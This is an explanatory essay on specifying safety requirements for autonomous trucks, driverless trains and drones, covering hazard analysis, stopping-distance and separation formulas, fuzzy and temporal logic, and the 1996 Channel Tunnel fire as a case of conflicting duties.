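Osborne and colleagues compared their method with a full hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply a list of prompts to every element of a design. Their method, with a smaller study aimed at the hazardous cases, had produced 32 requirements, three of them for the building's control system. The full study took 834 lines of analysis and produced no new requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the method saves work, but much weaker evidence that the 32 requirements are complete, because both studies used the same descriptions of the robot's tasks and both would miss any event the descriptions left out. Osborne and colleagues do not yet claim that the method works beyond one kind of robot in a controllable building.

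### How much of the world to describe

Both methods depend on a description of where the system will work and what it may encounter there. Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that analysts will miss foreseeable encounters if this description is too sparse, and will face too many combinations to tell which ones matter if it is too detailed.

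A full description of the system's environment would list every object the system could ever meet, with its size, colour, texture and so on. Osborne and Hawkins warn that such a list turns into requirements to detect and classify everything on it, which leads to over-engineered sensors and to software fitted too closely to its training examples. They prefer to start with a rough outline and add detail only when a safety analysis shows the need. For example, the outline might list "moisture" rather than "rainfall", because water can make a floor slippery or obscure a lens, and a spilled drink can make a floor slippery too. The relevant effects depend on the robot's tasks, tyres and camera, so the entry stays as "moisture" until the analyst knows what they are.

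For a truck, "smoke" could start in the same way. It might matter because it hides other vehicles, irritates a passenger's lungs or comes from a nearby fire. A developer of driverless buses will need the detail about lungs, but a developer of freight trucks that carry no people may never need it. Listing grass, tyre and diesel smoke separately at the start would add work without showing which differences change what the vehicle should do.

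This is somewhat circular, because analysts need the description to find the hazards, but need to know the hazards to decide what belongs in the description. Osborne and Hawkins propose developing the two together, with a fresh analysis after each design decision. That is sensible, but if the first rough outline doesn't include fire in any form, it is not obvious which later analysis would show that it is needed. Accident reports and interviews with drivers can help, since they don't depend on the description or the hazard analysis.

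Osborne and Hawkins also describe a reduced operating domain, a set of conditions in which the system may continue under restrictions. Under the truck rule, clear air is the normal domain, thin smoke puts the truck in the reduced domain, where it has to slow down, and dense smoke takes it out of both. The restrictions can also depend on combinations of conditions. Light haze may be harmless to a truck in good order but too much for one with a dirty sensor, and a requirement that considers weather and equipment separately would miss this.

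### From hazards to integrity levels on the railway

Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) applies hazard analysis on a much larger scale, to automatic train operation (ATO) systems that take over from a train driver. It is the work of engineers from manufacturers and railways including Hitachi, Siemens, Alstom, Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss and French national railways. It covers driverless trains with an attendant aboard and unattended trains (GoA4), which have no staff aboard who could take over. The version of 19 December 2025 examines three parts of the onboard system: the driving module, which controls traction, braking and doors; the processing module, which reacts to incidents in place of the driver and attendant; and the repository, which handles data and communication with the trackside.

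The engineers applied the failure questions described above to each output of each function. They traced each failure from the function to the module and then to the whole railway, named the resulting hazard, and classified it by the worst accident it could cause. That severity set a starting limit on how often the function may fail. The limit is one failure in a billion hours (roughly 114,000 years of continuous running) if the accident could kill many people, and one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) if it could cause only a minor injury.

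They then looked for anything outside the three modules that would prevent the accident. If existing technical rules already controlled the hazard completely, they analysed it no further. Speeding was one such hazard, because an independent train protection system prevents it. For most hazards, they had to estimate the effect of separate safety barriers. If the driving module applies power while the doors are open, for example, another system blocks the power. If the module fails to hold the train at a platform, the train can roll only where the track slopes. Each barrier allows the function to fail more often. The failure rate finally allowed determines the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that governs how rigorously engineers must develop the function. Basic Integrity is below level 1 and is the cheapest.

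The designers had assumed that every function of the driving module could stay at Basic Integrity, which would keep the module compatible with trains that still have a driver. The safety team could not confirm this and found that seven of the module's 14 functions needed stricter limits. Regulating traction and braking needs a limit of one failure in ten million hours, which corresponds to level 2, and starting the door-opening sequence needs one in a billion hours, which corresponds to level 4. The limits are probably stricter because a driver in the cab can step in when the software makes a mistake, so without one the same software has to be more reliable. The team suggested documenting any barriers the designers had left out, adding new ones, or having the processing module supervise the driving module's hazardous outputs.

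The engineers found no technical code for driverless trains on complex railways, and the existing codes are written for trains with drivers. They also judged existing driverless metros too different to serve as a reference for any hazard.

### Why emergencies stayed open

The analysis left emergency handling unfinished. The engineers worked from a specification that contained technical use cases, which describe how parts of the system exchange information. They also needed operational use cases, which describe, step by step, what the railway expects to happen when there is a fire or a passenger pulls the alarm. Without these, they could not properly assess evacuation, communication with passengers or the processing module's specific reactions to danger. They noted that another team in the same project might already have written the missing cases.

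On a train with a driver, the passenger alarm sounds in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it within ten seconds. The driver can override the braking or start the train again, for instance to get out of a tunnel. On an unattended train, the alarm might go to a control centre, but the radio link may not work everywhere. If nobody answers, automatic braking could leave a burning train in a tunnel. The rule was safe because the driver could judge when not to follow it, but its text describes the driver only as someone who acknowledges an alarm.

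A burning train should be able to keep running until it reaches a station or a rescue point, and it cannot do that if the driving module, which controls its traction, fails. The engineers leave it to the designers to decide whether this makes the driving module safety-relevant after all, or whether the processing module should take over traction during a fire.

Some of the permitted failure rates need to be treated with care. Monitoring the fire alarm, for example, is allowed one failure in 100,000 hours, which gives it the low grade of Basic Integrity. But several of the barriers listed against that function are only proposals. They include an automatic reaction that takes the train to a safe place and opens the doors, and a way of telling passengers in a tunnel which direction to walk so that they do not follow the smoke. Staff used to do much of this. The railway should not rely on the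 low grade unless it builds those barriers.

The function that chooses the train's reaction to an incident presents a similar difficulty. Its limit is one failure in ten million hours, but the right reactions are among the open points, and an engineer cannot count incorrect reactions until somebody has defined the correct ones. The integrity level determines how carefully to build the function, but the judgement the driver used to exercise still has to be specified.

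The engineers also describe an organisational failure. An earlier project had already identified some of these problems, but its safety team did little more than give the designers a list of hazards. Some of the gaps remained in the next version of the specification, and the later team did not know whether anyone had scheduled time to close them.

### Can such a list ever be complete?

An experienced driver could take a few minutes to add cases to the truck table, such as a car reversing out of the smoke towards the truck, or a cloud of leaking ammonia that looks exactly like fog. An obvious objection to this approach is that the real world will always contain something the list does not. Dghaym, Turnock and colleagues (2019), who worked on uncrewed vessels and aircraft, largely concede this in *Developing a Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*. They write that it may not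 be feasible to describe fully, before deployment, the conditions such a system will meet and how it should respond.

The usual reply is that the list does not have to contain every event. Smoke, dust, spray and a swarm of insects can all hide a stopped car, but the hazard is the same, and a truck that can always stop within its clear distance is protected against all of them, including causes that nobody thought of. Engineers can therefore argue that the list covers every hazard, and there are far fewer hazards than causes. Operating limits cover situations outside the conditions that the engineers have analysed. The system has to leave such a situation safely, usually by stopping, and does not need a specific response to each strange event.

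This is a good reply, but it works best for collisions. In the ammonia cloud example, the requirement about clear distance would make a driverless bus slow down and perhaps stop beside the leak, which would help it avoid hitting something but expose its passengers to poisoning. If nobody has listed poisoning as a hazard, analysing the collision hazard more carefully will not reveal the omission. Osborne and colleagues warn that analysts using their method may miss critical interactions if the description of the environment lacks a key element.

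Writing requirements precisely exposes some gaps. When Dghaym and colleagues began to model a mission for several uncrewed vehicles in a formal language, they had to ask whether every vehicle must be present before the mission starts, and they added a requirement for a minimum number. Then they asked whether a vehicle could leave partway through. If it could, the minimum would hold at the start but not throughout. The truck's condition for resuming raises the same question. Visibility may be good enough when the truck sets off but too poor two minutes later, so the developer has to decide whether the condition applies only at departure. The table does not specify this, so the trigger condition has to detect smoke that returns.

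The argument from operating limits also has a weakness, because the truck has to recognise those limits with the same sensors and software that may have misread the scene. Dghaym and colleagues point to separate monitoring software that checks an artificial intelligence's decisions against a defined safe range and, if one falls outside it, triggers a failsafe action such as telling a drone to loiter or a vessel to surface. A truck in smoke on a busy highway has no equally dependable failsafe action, so its developer has to analyse that action as a decision that could itself be wrong, late or missing.

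## Can "safe speed" and "extreme caution" be turned into numbers?

The requirements derived from section 392.14 contain several "set" values that a developer still has to choose. The duty to slow down is the easiest part to put into numbers, because the answer follows from how the truck brakes. If the sensors can confirm that the next 50 metres of road are empty, the developer can calculate the highest speed from which the truck can stop within that distance.

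### Stopping within the visible distance

A vehicle travels some way at full speed before it starts to brake, while the driver or the software reacts. At a speed v and with a reaction time t, this distance is vt. The vehicle then slows at a steady rate a and comes to rest after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a further v²/(2a). It can stop in time as long as the two distances together do not exceed the visible distance d. At the limit they are equal to it:

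d = vt + v²/(2a)

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives the quadratic equation v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0. Its positive solution is the highest safe speed:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

Suppose the truck can see 50 metres, reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The limit is then v = −5 + √525 = 17.9 metres a second, or about 64 km/h (40 mph). If a heavy load and a wet road reduce the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 14.6 metres a second, about 52 km/h. At the original braking rate, an extra second of reaction time lowers the limit by about the same amount. On a road too narrow for two vehicles to pass, an oncoming vehicle needs half the visible distance to stop. That leaves the truck 25 metres, so with a one-second reaction and braking at 5 metres per second squared, its limit is 11.6 metres a second, about 42 km/h.

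This improves on "extreme caution" because a tester can use a recording to work out the permitted speed at each moment and pass or fail the truck.

The formula does not show when conditions become "sufficiently dangerous" to stop altogether, though. With only five metres of visible road, it still gives a maximum speed of about 13 km/h.

### When the figures are wrong

The calculation works only if the truck's estimate of visible distance is accurate. Suppose the estimate is 50 metres when the true distance is 40, and the truck drives at the 64 km/h permitted for 50 metres. It will hit a stopped car at 36 km/h. Visible distance also depends on the object. A sensor may detect a lit trailer from much farther away than a person in dark clothes, so the calculation should use the distance for the hardest object to detect that the truck must not hit. A later section covers how a system measures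 visibility in smoke.

Braking is just as uncertain. If a truck's speed is set for braking at 5 metres per second squared but it achieves only 3, it will still be moving at about 41 km/h at the end of its 50 metres. The truck can't measure its maximum braking without braking hard, so it has to estimate it from the load, the tyres, the slope and the weather.

The formula also leaves out the traffic behind, so a truck can obey it and still cause a pile-up. A car may be following at 100 km/h through the same smoke, with the same 50 metres of visibility, reaction time and brakes. If the truck is moving at 64 km/h when it comes into view, the car needs only about 20 metres of the gap to slow to the truck's speed. But if the truck has stopped in the lane, the car hits it at about 84 km/h.

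### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A driver who treats everything beyond the visible distance as stationary will be too cautious in ordinary traffic, because the car ahead also needs room to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model proposed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, accounts for that stopping distance. *Bounding the open context* (University of York, 2020), by Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch, describes the model as a set of formal constraints on the paths a vehicle may take. Engineers can use these constraints to specify the vehicle's behaviour and to monitor it on the road.

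The best known of them concerns the gap to the car in front. If that car brakes as hard as it can, the vehicle behind must have room to react, brake and stop without touching it. In simplified form, the gap is the follower's whole stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance:

gap = vt + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here u is the speed of the car in front and b is how hard it brakes. Mobileye's own version also allows for the follower speeding up during its reaction time. If both vehicles travel at 90 km/h, react in a second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, the required gap is 25 metres. It rises to 48 metres if the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared.

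Somebody must therefore decide how hard the car in front might brake, and this choice can nearly double the required following distance. In smoke, even the larger distance may be too short, because the car in front could hit a stationary truck and stop far more abruptly than it could by braking. Burton recommends tailoring such rules to specific driving scenarios, for instance to allow for longer braking distances on wet roads.

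### How aviation put numbers on "well clear"

Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a stopping distance cannot be used to keep them apart. US regulations require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and forbid a pilot who must give way from passing over, under or ahead of another aircraft "unless well clear". Hardy, Jack and Hoffler note in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations* that with a pilot aboard, the meaning of "well clear" depends on that pilot's ability, judgement and preferences. A drone instead carries a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors to find other aircraft and helps a remote pilot or the drone's own software keep away from them. This system needs "well clear" to be defined as a boundary that a computer can calculate.

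The definition that American regulators, researchers and manufacturers agreed on appears in Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. A drone is no longer well clear when all of these conditions hold at once:

- The two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
- If both keep their present course and speed, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
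- A measure called modified tau, which estimates the time until they are closest, is 35 seconds or less.

Plain tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. It gives a misleading answer when they fly side by side at almost the same speed. At 3,900 feet apart and closing at 10 feet a second, tau is a comfortable 390 seconds, but a sudden turn by either aircraft could bring them together much sooner. Modified tau adds a protective circle with a radius D of 4,000 feet. Inside the circle its value is zero. Outside, for a horizontal distance r and a closing speed c, it is

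modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

For two aircraft 15,000 feet apart and closing at 400 feet a second, plain tau is 37.5 seconds and modified tau is 34.8. If they are also at similar heights and on course to pass close together, the drone is no longer well clear, even though the aircraft are nearly three miles apart.

A government research panel compared several candidate definitions of "well clear", drawing on work by NASA, the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, report that the panel tuned two of them so that each gave a 1.5 per cent risk of a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. This risk was apparently counted among pairs of aircraft that had already crossed the boundary. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet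 horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Several combinations of time and distance can meet the same risk target, so the panel needed other reasons for choosing between them. The trade magazine Inside GNSS reported agreement on an earlier version with a vertical limit of 700 feet. That version was the best at avoiding urgent instructions to climb or descend issued by TCAS, the collision avoidance system aboard many crewed aircraft. But Johnson and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers accept 500 feet of vertical separation between an aircraft flying visually and one flying on instruments. Under the 700-foot limit, a drone that a controller had correctly kept 500 feet away would have counted as too close. The later limit of 450 feet avoids that conflict.

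The values therefore come from a risk target and the need to fit two existing systems, rather than from any study of what pilots meant by the words. They also affect the cost of equipment. Hardy and colleagues simulated drones meeting another aircraft head-on. Under the agreed definition, a drone had to begin turning at least 3.4 nautical miles away, even at its most favourable speed. With a horizontal limit of 1,500 feet and no time condition, that distance fell to 1.5 nautical miles. Manufacturers have a reason to want a tighter boundary, because it lets a drone carry a smaller and cheaper radar.

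There was a good technical case for a smaller boundary in some encounters. TCAS cannot detect aircraft without a transponder, so a drone meeting one does not have to stay outside the TCAS alerting zone. In *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, Chen, Gill and colleagues simulated a million encounters each for small and larger drones. Their main candidate boundaries had a looser risk target of 5 per cent. For small drones with perfect sensors, they found no statistically significant difference in near-collision risk between any of the candidates and the much larger agreed boundary. They preferred a simple candidate with no time condition because of its pattern of alerts, and warned that real sensors would increase the risk.

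| Version of "well clear" | Horizontal limit | Time limit | Vertical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agreement | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 700 ft |
| Published standard | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 450 ft |
| Candidate preferred for aircraft without transponders | 2,200 ft | none | 450 ft |
| Working definition for small drones | 2,000 ft | none reported | 250 ft |

The last row comes from *Safe separation defined*, by AOPA, the American pilots' association. A time limit alone can give strange results for small aircraft. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) criticises a proposal to define staying well clear as the period from two minutes to 30 seconds before a possible collision. For two drones flying at each other, each at 74 metres a second, that puts the boundary between 4.4 and 17.7 kilometres away. The drones may be the size of a pigeon, and their chance of colliding is negligible even at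 one kilometre. The proposal also does not specify whether to use a drone's present, planned, cruising or maximum speed.

How the conditions are combined matters as much as the numbers in them. Thipphavong and colleagues mainly set out to define a zone in which drones must not manoeuvre vertically, in case the other aircraft's TCAS is about to order its crew to climb or descend. Under the draft standard, an encounter fell within the zone only if the two aircraft would reach the same height within 50 seconds and would be less than 800 feet apart vertically at their closest. An aircraft flying level 300 feet above the drone never reaches the same height, so it would have fallen outside the zone even though TCAS could well order its crew to climb. Replacing "and" with "or" closed the gap. The researchers checked the competing versions on 1.3 million simulated encounters.

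This work lets aviation researchers compare avoidance methods against a common limit, as *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) does with the 4,000-foot, 35-second and 450-foot values. Programmers can also write the boundary into a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether a formal requirement is being met. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes building such a monitor and verifying its code. But a boundary in feet assumes that the drone knows where both aircraft are. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) notes that the usual kind of definition assumes exact positions, and extends it to allow for error. A truck has the same problem when its estimate of how far it can see is uncertain.

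### Why an exact number can still be wrong

These numbers are contestable because legal language has what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture". *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) summarises Hart's 1961 argument that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". Black smoke that hides the road just beyond the bonnet is in the core of "sufficiently dangerous". Thin haze at dusk, steam from a factory and dust behind a tractor are in the penumbra, where the rule doesn't settle whether it applies. Better drafting can shrink the penumbra but can't remove it, because nobody foresees every case.

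A numerical threshold makes it easy to check whether a truck has complied, but the threshold may not suit the situation. Suppose a specification requires the truck to stop whenever visibility falls below 50 metres. The truck would stop in its lane at 49 metres even on a straight, empty road with a wide view behind, where it has no good reason to stop. It would also comply with the specification if it drove on at 51 metres with worn tyres and a queue hidden round the bend. If drifting smoke makes visibility waver between 49 and 51 metres, the truck will repeatedly stop and start unless the developer adds a higher threshold for setting off again.

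The standard well-clear limits for drones are as precise near airports as they are en route, but they suit en-route flight, and aircraft near airports routinely fly closer together. When experiments applied the limits near airports, alerts came so often that remote pilots had trouble telling which encounters needed action. They responded more slowly, and lost separation more often and more severely, than pilots in earlier en-route tests.

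Li draws a much stronger conclusion from open texture and several related properties, arguing that some tasks will resist reliable automation however good the models become, so people should lead and AI should assist. His leading example is planning treatment for a cancer patient whose family disagrees about the plan. He deliberately excludes physical tasks, so his argument doesn't apply directly to a truck. The history of "well clear" is another reason not to apply the argument too broadly. A standards body chose a number for that vague phrase, accepted that the number would be wrong in some cases, and later revised it.

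He borrows a more useful distinction here from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, between lacking information and disagreeing about what the same information means. Brake tests can supply missing information, such as the distance a truck needs to stop on wet asphalt. But sensors cannot resolve a disagreement about how much risk of a collision from behind justifies driving on through smoke. Someone with the authority to decide has to do so, and should say openly that it is a decision.

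### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic is one response to the problem of sharp thresholds, because it lets a statement be partly true. It gives "the smoke is dangerous" a value between 0 and 1, where ordinary logic allows only true or false, so haze might score 0.2 and a dense plume 0.9.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies this to a care robot. The robot should open the curtains when a user asks, unless she is undressed. If she is undressed but highly distressed, it should still open them. The robot therefore has to judge whether she is dressed and whether she is highly distressed.

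For clothing, the user scores each type of garment, such as 0.4 for a T-shirt, 0.5 for trousers and 1 for a dress, and the robot considers her dressed if the total reaches 0.8. A sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) fall well short. But adding scores can mislead the robot. If the accessory scores were slightly different, at around 0.1 each, someone in a T-shirt, a hat, a sock, a belt and a tie could reach 0.8 without trousers.

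Calculating distress takes more steps. The robot converts the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into degrees of membership in groups such as "old" or "high". It then applies rules such as "an old person with high readings on all three measures is highly distressed". It weights each rule by the degree to which the rule's least satisfied condition is met. Finally, it takes the weighted average of the rules' results, counting low distress as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. In the worked example the average is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 cut-off for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains.

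The fuzzy calculation therefore still ends at a fixed threshold, with the usual problems of thresholds. At 0.59 the curtains would have stayed closed. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with this one case and do not test whether its decisions match those of carers or patients. Developers would also have more numbers to justify than before, because they would have to choose every group boundary and every rule.

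Graded values are more attractive when the response can be graded, as with a truck's speed, but the stopping formula already lowers the speed smoothly as visibility falls, and its numbers have a physical meaning that a tester can check. Fuzzy logic might be worth the trouble for combining weak signs of danger that have no common unit, such as a faint grey patch on the camera, a slight rise in air temperature and an unconfirmed report from another driver, though the decision to stop would still need a cut-off.

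### Software that asks for the missing number

Vague wording can also go unnoticed in a specification, and software can help catch it. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a requirement in English, prompts its writer to clarify anything unclear, and then translates the result into signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time.

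The tool looks for three kinds of vagueness: missing times ("soon"), missing quantities ("speed is high") and missing logical links between conditions. A language model trained for the purpose detects the gap, and another writes a question about it. The tool adds the answer to the requirement and checks again until it finds nothing missing. Next it looks for ambiguous wording, such as "it" when a sentence mentions two signals. It does this by generating several possible formulas, translating them back into English and asking the requirement's author about their differences.

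Fang and colleagues compared the tool with 16 alternatives on two public collections of requirements. Its formulas matched 67 and 71 per cent of the symbols in the reference formulas, against 53 and 57 per cent for the best earlier system. When tested on sample signals that either satisfied or violated the reference formula, the tool's formulas gave the correct verdict 83 and 85 per cent of the time. Results were better on the requirements known to be unclear. After people experienced in the logic had answered the tool's questions, 91.5 to 98.4 per cent of the final formulas were correct, depending on the type of defect.

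The tool spotted vagueness with 91 per cent accuracy on a purpose-built test set, compared with 79 per cent for computer science students with some training and 68 per cent for the best general-purpose model. The general-purpose models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Resolving a requirement took an average of 3.7 rounds of questions, which seems a modest effort for a safety rule.

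However, the worked example shows why a person who can read the logic still has to check the result. The original sentence requires that if one signal exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds, a second signal will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The tool rightly prompts the user to specify how much the second signal should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers that it should decrease by 0.5, starting when the first signal first exceeds 0.2. But the final formula requires the second signal to stay below 0.5 instead of falling by 0.5, and it counts the 30 seconds from the start of the recording.

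The tests also differ from the truck rule in a way that makes the tool look better. To create vague sentences for training and for the detection tests, the researchers had a language model remove or blur details in complete requirements, turning "speed exceeds 50" into "speed is high". The correct number was therefore in the original requirement, whereas Section 392.14 never had one. Given the sentence "The truck shall stop promptly if the smoke is dangerously thick", a tool of this kind should prompt the developer to specify how promptly and how thick. If the developer types "two seconds" and "20 metres", the tool stops prompting, whether the 20 metres came from brake tests with a loaded truck or from a guess.

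## How are exceptions and conflicting duties written in logic?

Two requirements can clash even if the numbers in each are well chosen. A driverless train may have one sensible rule to keep going if it catches fire in a tunnel and another to stop if something is wrong with its wheels. When the rules are written in English, readers can easily overlook the clash because they tend to assume that one rule takes priority. If engineers write both rules in a formal logic, software can search for situations where they clash, and the engineers then have to state which rule takes priority.

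### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic to statements about time. Ordinary logic combines statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Linear temporal logic, the basic version, adds operators that apply to a whole sequence of moments, such as the recording of a journey. The most useful are:

- **always P**: P is true now and at every later moment.
- **eventually P**: P is true now or at some later moment.
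- **P until Q**: Q is true now or becomes true later, and P is true at every moment before that.

In papers, the symbols □, ◇ and U mean "always", "eventually" and "until". "The truck stays stopped until the road is clear" becomes "stopped U clear". Under the standard definition, this formula also requires that the road eventually become clear, which the truck cannot guarantee, so engineers sometimes use a weaker "until" without that condition.

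Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how much time passes between them. A truck that slows down an hour after entering smoke therefore satisfies "if there is smoke, eventually slow down". Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "eventually within 5 seconds". Signal temporal logic, the language of ClarifySTL's output, also has time limits. It describes measured quantities and gives a score for how much the vehicle met or broke a requirement by.

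Suppose a truck's speed limit is 64 km/h, as worked out earlier for 50 metres of clear road. If four successive readings are 60, 62, 66 and 58 km/h, the margins are 4, 2, −2 and 6. The score for an "always" requirement is the smallest margin, here −2, so the truck broke the rule by 2 km/h. The score for an "eventually" requirement is the largest margin, because the requirement has to be met only once. If the clear distance must eventually exceed 100 metres and the readings are 40, 70 and 90, the highest reading is 10 metres short and the score is −10.

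The score lets a tester tell a near miss from a gross failure, but it depends on a single moment. A truck that exceeds the limit by 2 km/h for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that does so for ten minutes. When two requirements are joined by "and", the score is the smaller of the two margins, even if one is in km/h and the other in metres. Developers therefore have to put the margins on a common scale, which means deciding how many metres of visibility count as much as one km/h.

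### A tunnel fire in two formulas

The European rail engineers whose hazard analysis appears above wanted a burning train to be able to run on to a station or rescue point. Suppose a railway gives an unattended train that duty, along with a duty to stop for danger:

Drive-out rule: always (fire → (moving until out))

Stop rule: always (danger → eventually within 60 seconds stopped)

The arrow means "if ... then". "Out" is true when the train is outside the tunnel or at a station. "Danger" is true when there is an obstacle on the track or the train has a serious fault. The 60-second figure is invented.

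Suppose the train is on fire and travelling at 100 km/h, 10 km from the tunnel exit, when a serious fault appears. The stop rule requires it to be at a standstill at some moment within the next 60 seconds. It can cover at most 1.7 km in that time, so it would still be in the tunnel, where the drive-out rule requires it to be moving at that same moment. The train therefore cannot obey both rules. If the exit were 500 metres away, it could obey both by leaving the tunnel and then stopping.

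Software that looks only for a journey satisfying both formulas will miss this conflict, because a journey without a fire satisfies both. The engineer has to check whether the train can still obey both rules from every state it might reach.

The obvious repair is to add an exception at the start of the drive-out rule:

always ((fire and not danger) → (moving until out))

This works only if the fault appears before the fire or at the same moment. If the fire starts first, there is a moment with fire and no danger, and at that moment the train acquires a duty to keep moving until it is out. A fault five minutes later does not cancel the duty. The exception has to go inside the "until":

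always (fire → (moving until (out or danger)))

Now the duty to keep moving ends as soon as danger appears. But if the fault warning flickers off while the train is braking, "danger" becomes false and the duty returns. The developer can prevent this by having the software treat the danger as present until a person clears it.

The same method would also work if the fire took priority and the train drove on despite the fault. Both versions are consistent, so the logic can't determine which is safer. It is fairly clear that a train should stop for a rockfall, since it cannot drive through one, but for a fault warning somebody has to compare the risk of derailing a burning train with the risk of stopping it in a tunnel full of smoke.

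### The Channel Tunnel, 18 November 1996

Eurotunnel, which runs the Channel Tunnel between France and England, once had to make that comparison during a real fire. Its policy was to drive a burning train out of the tunnel so that firefighters could fight the fire in the open. On the evening of 18 November 1996, a shuttle carrying lorries and their drivers entered from the French side with a fire on board.

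Commercial Motor's *The Fire* (1999) gives the sequence of events. At 21:49 a detector in the tunnel sent an unconfirmed fire alarm, and there had been four more by 21:52. The control centre warned the driver of a possible fire at 21:51, and a confirmed alarm arrived at 21:53. At 21:57 a major alarm, meaning that the train had a fault that might derail it, appeared on the train manager's display, and the stop lamp lit in the driver's cab. The driver made a controlled stop at 21:58 beside a door to the service tunnel, with more than 30 km to go.

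Here the fire came before the fault, so an exception at the start of the rule would have failed. The driver gave the stop lamp priority, as the repaired formula does, but smoke still enveloped the locomotive and the coach where the lorry drivers were sitting. According to Hope, who reported on Eurotunnel's internal inquiry for the trade magazine Railway Gazette, the passengers could not get out for 25 minutes. Nobody died, but a minister told parliament the next day that eight people had gone to hospital, two of them in a serious but not life-threatening condition (Hansard, 1996).

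The Channel Tunnel Safety Authority, a British and French body, conducted the official inquiry. Ramesh (1997), in *Chunnel staff at fault over train fire*, reports its finding that the drive-out plan failed because an alarm made the driver stop and the overhead line then lost power. The loss of power reveals another weakness in the drive-out formula, which requires the train to keep moving even if it can't. The formula needs an exception for a train without power, and a plan for what happens next.

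Both formulas also have nothing to cover the time after the train stops. Eurotunnel's inquiry set a target of completing evacuation within five minutes of a stop, which would make a third rule:

always ((fire and stopped and not out) → eventually within 5 minutes evacuated)

That rule is easy to write but was hard to meet in 1996. The crew could not tell the control centre exactly which door they had stopped beside, so the centre could not open it for them. The centre also misapplied the rules for managing smoke. The Safety Authority blamed procedures that were "too complex and demanding" and staff who lacked the necessary training. Ramesh quotes its finding that staff had forgotten some instructions and applied others late or in the wrong order. A computer would probably not have forgotten the instructions, but it would have had the same trouble identifying the door.

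Hope describes another pair of duties that clashed the same night. To keep smoke out of the second rail tunnel, controllers had to quickly close the ducts connecting the two tunnels. They also had to close large doors at the underground crossovers, but the door motors could not overcome a difference in air pressure between the tunnels, which open ducts would have evened out. One door stopped short and left a gap of up to 20 mm. The control centre's display showed the door as not confirmed closed, which was a key reason the fans were late in blowing the smoke away from the passengers. Where a designer can prevent such a clash, that is better than any exception. Eurotunnel largely resolved this one without ranking the duties, by deciding to keep the doors closed whenever trains were not using the crossovers, so the duties seldom clash.

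The Safety Authority recommended that Eurotunnel abandon the drive-out policy, and Eurotunnel changed it for freight shuttles. According to IFSEC Global, the fire had grown from around 1.5 megawatts before the train entered the tunnel to 10 megawatts, which was a good argument for stopping early. But Hope points out that stopping increases the risk of damage to the tunnel, and the insurance bill for this fire was likely to exceed £200 million. Eurotunnel therefore planned places in the tunnel where a burning shuttle would, if possible, stop under water sprays. TunnelTalk's *Channel Tunnel fire investigation recommendations* (2016) reports that Eurotunnel completed four in 2010 at a cost of €20 million.

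Passenger trains kept the old priority. Demetriou (2017), in *Developing new evacuation procedures for the Channel Tunnel*, gives driving out to an emergency siding as their standard procedure. The right order of the two duties therefore depends on the type of train, and a formula copied from one type to the other would put them in the wrong order, even though it would be consistent and checkable.

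### Rules that give way

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you add more. Everyday rules don't work this way. If a train is on fire, it is reasonable to conclude that it should keep moving, until you learn that there is a rockfall ahead. Defeasible logic handles this with defeasible rules, which hold unless a stated exception or a stronger rule overrides them, so a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

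For the tunnel, an engineer would write "fire normally means keep moving", "danger normally means stop", and a separate statement that the second rule is stronger. The software then concludes that the train should keep moving if there is only a fire, and stop if there is also a fault. If the engineer forgets the statement about strength, most versions of the logic yield neither conclusion in the second case, which is safer than yielding both but leaves the train without an instruction.

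Deontic logic deals with what an agent must or may do. The temporal formulas above describe what the train does, whereas a deontic statement about what it ought to do can remain true even when the train does something else. This makes it possible to write rules for what to do after a breach. Suppose a train must never stop in the tunnel, but if it does, it must stop beside an escape door. If both rules are written as plain descriptions, the second has no effect, because the first excludes the only case it covers. In a suitable deontic logic, both duties hold, and the second specifies what the train must do if it breaks the first.

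*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of formal methods for automated driving, describes early work that used deontic logic to represent traffic laws as obligations that a driver may sometimes violate with justification. The survey also describes "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance. If a car cannot obey every rule, it breaks a lower-ranked one to satisfy a higher-ranked one, for example by crossing a line to avoid an obstacle.

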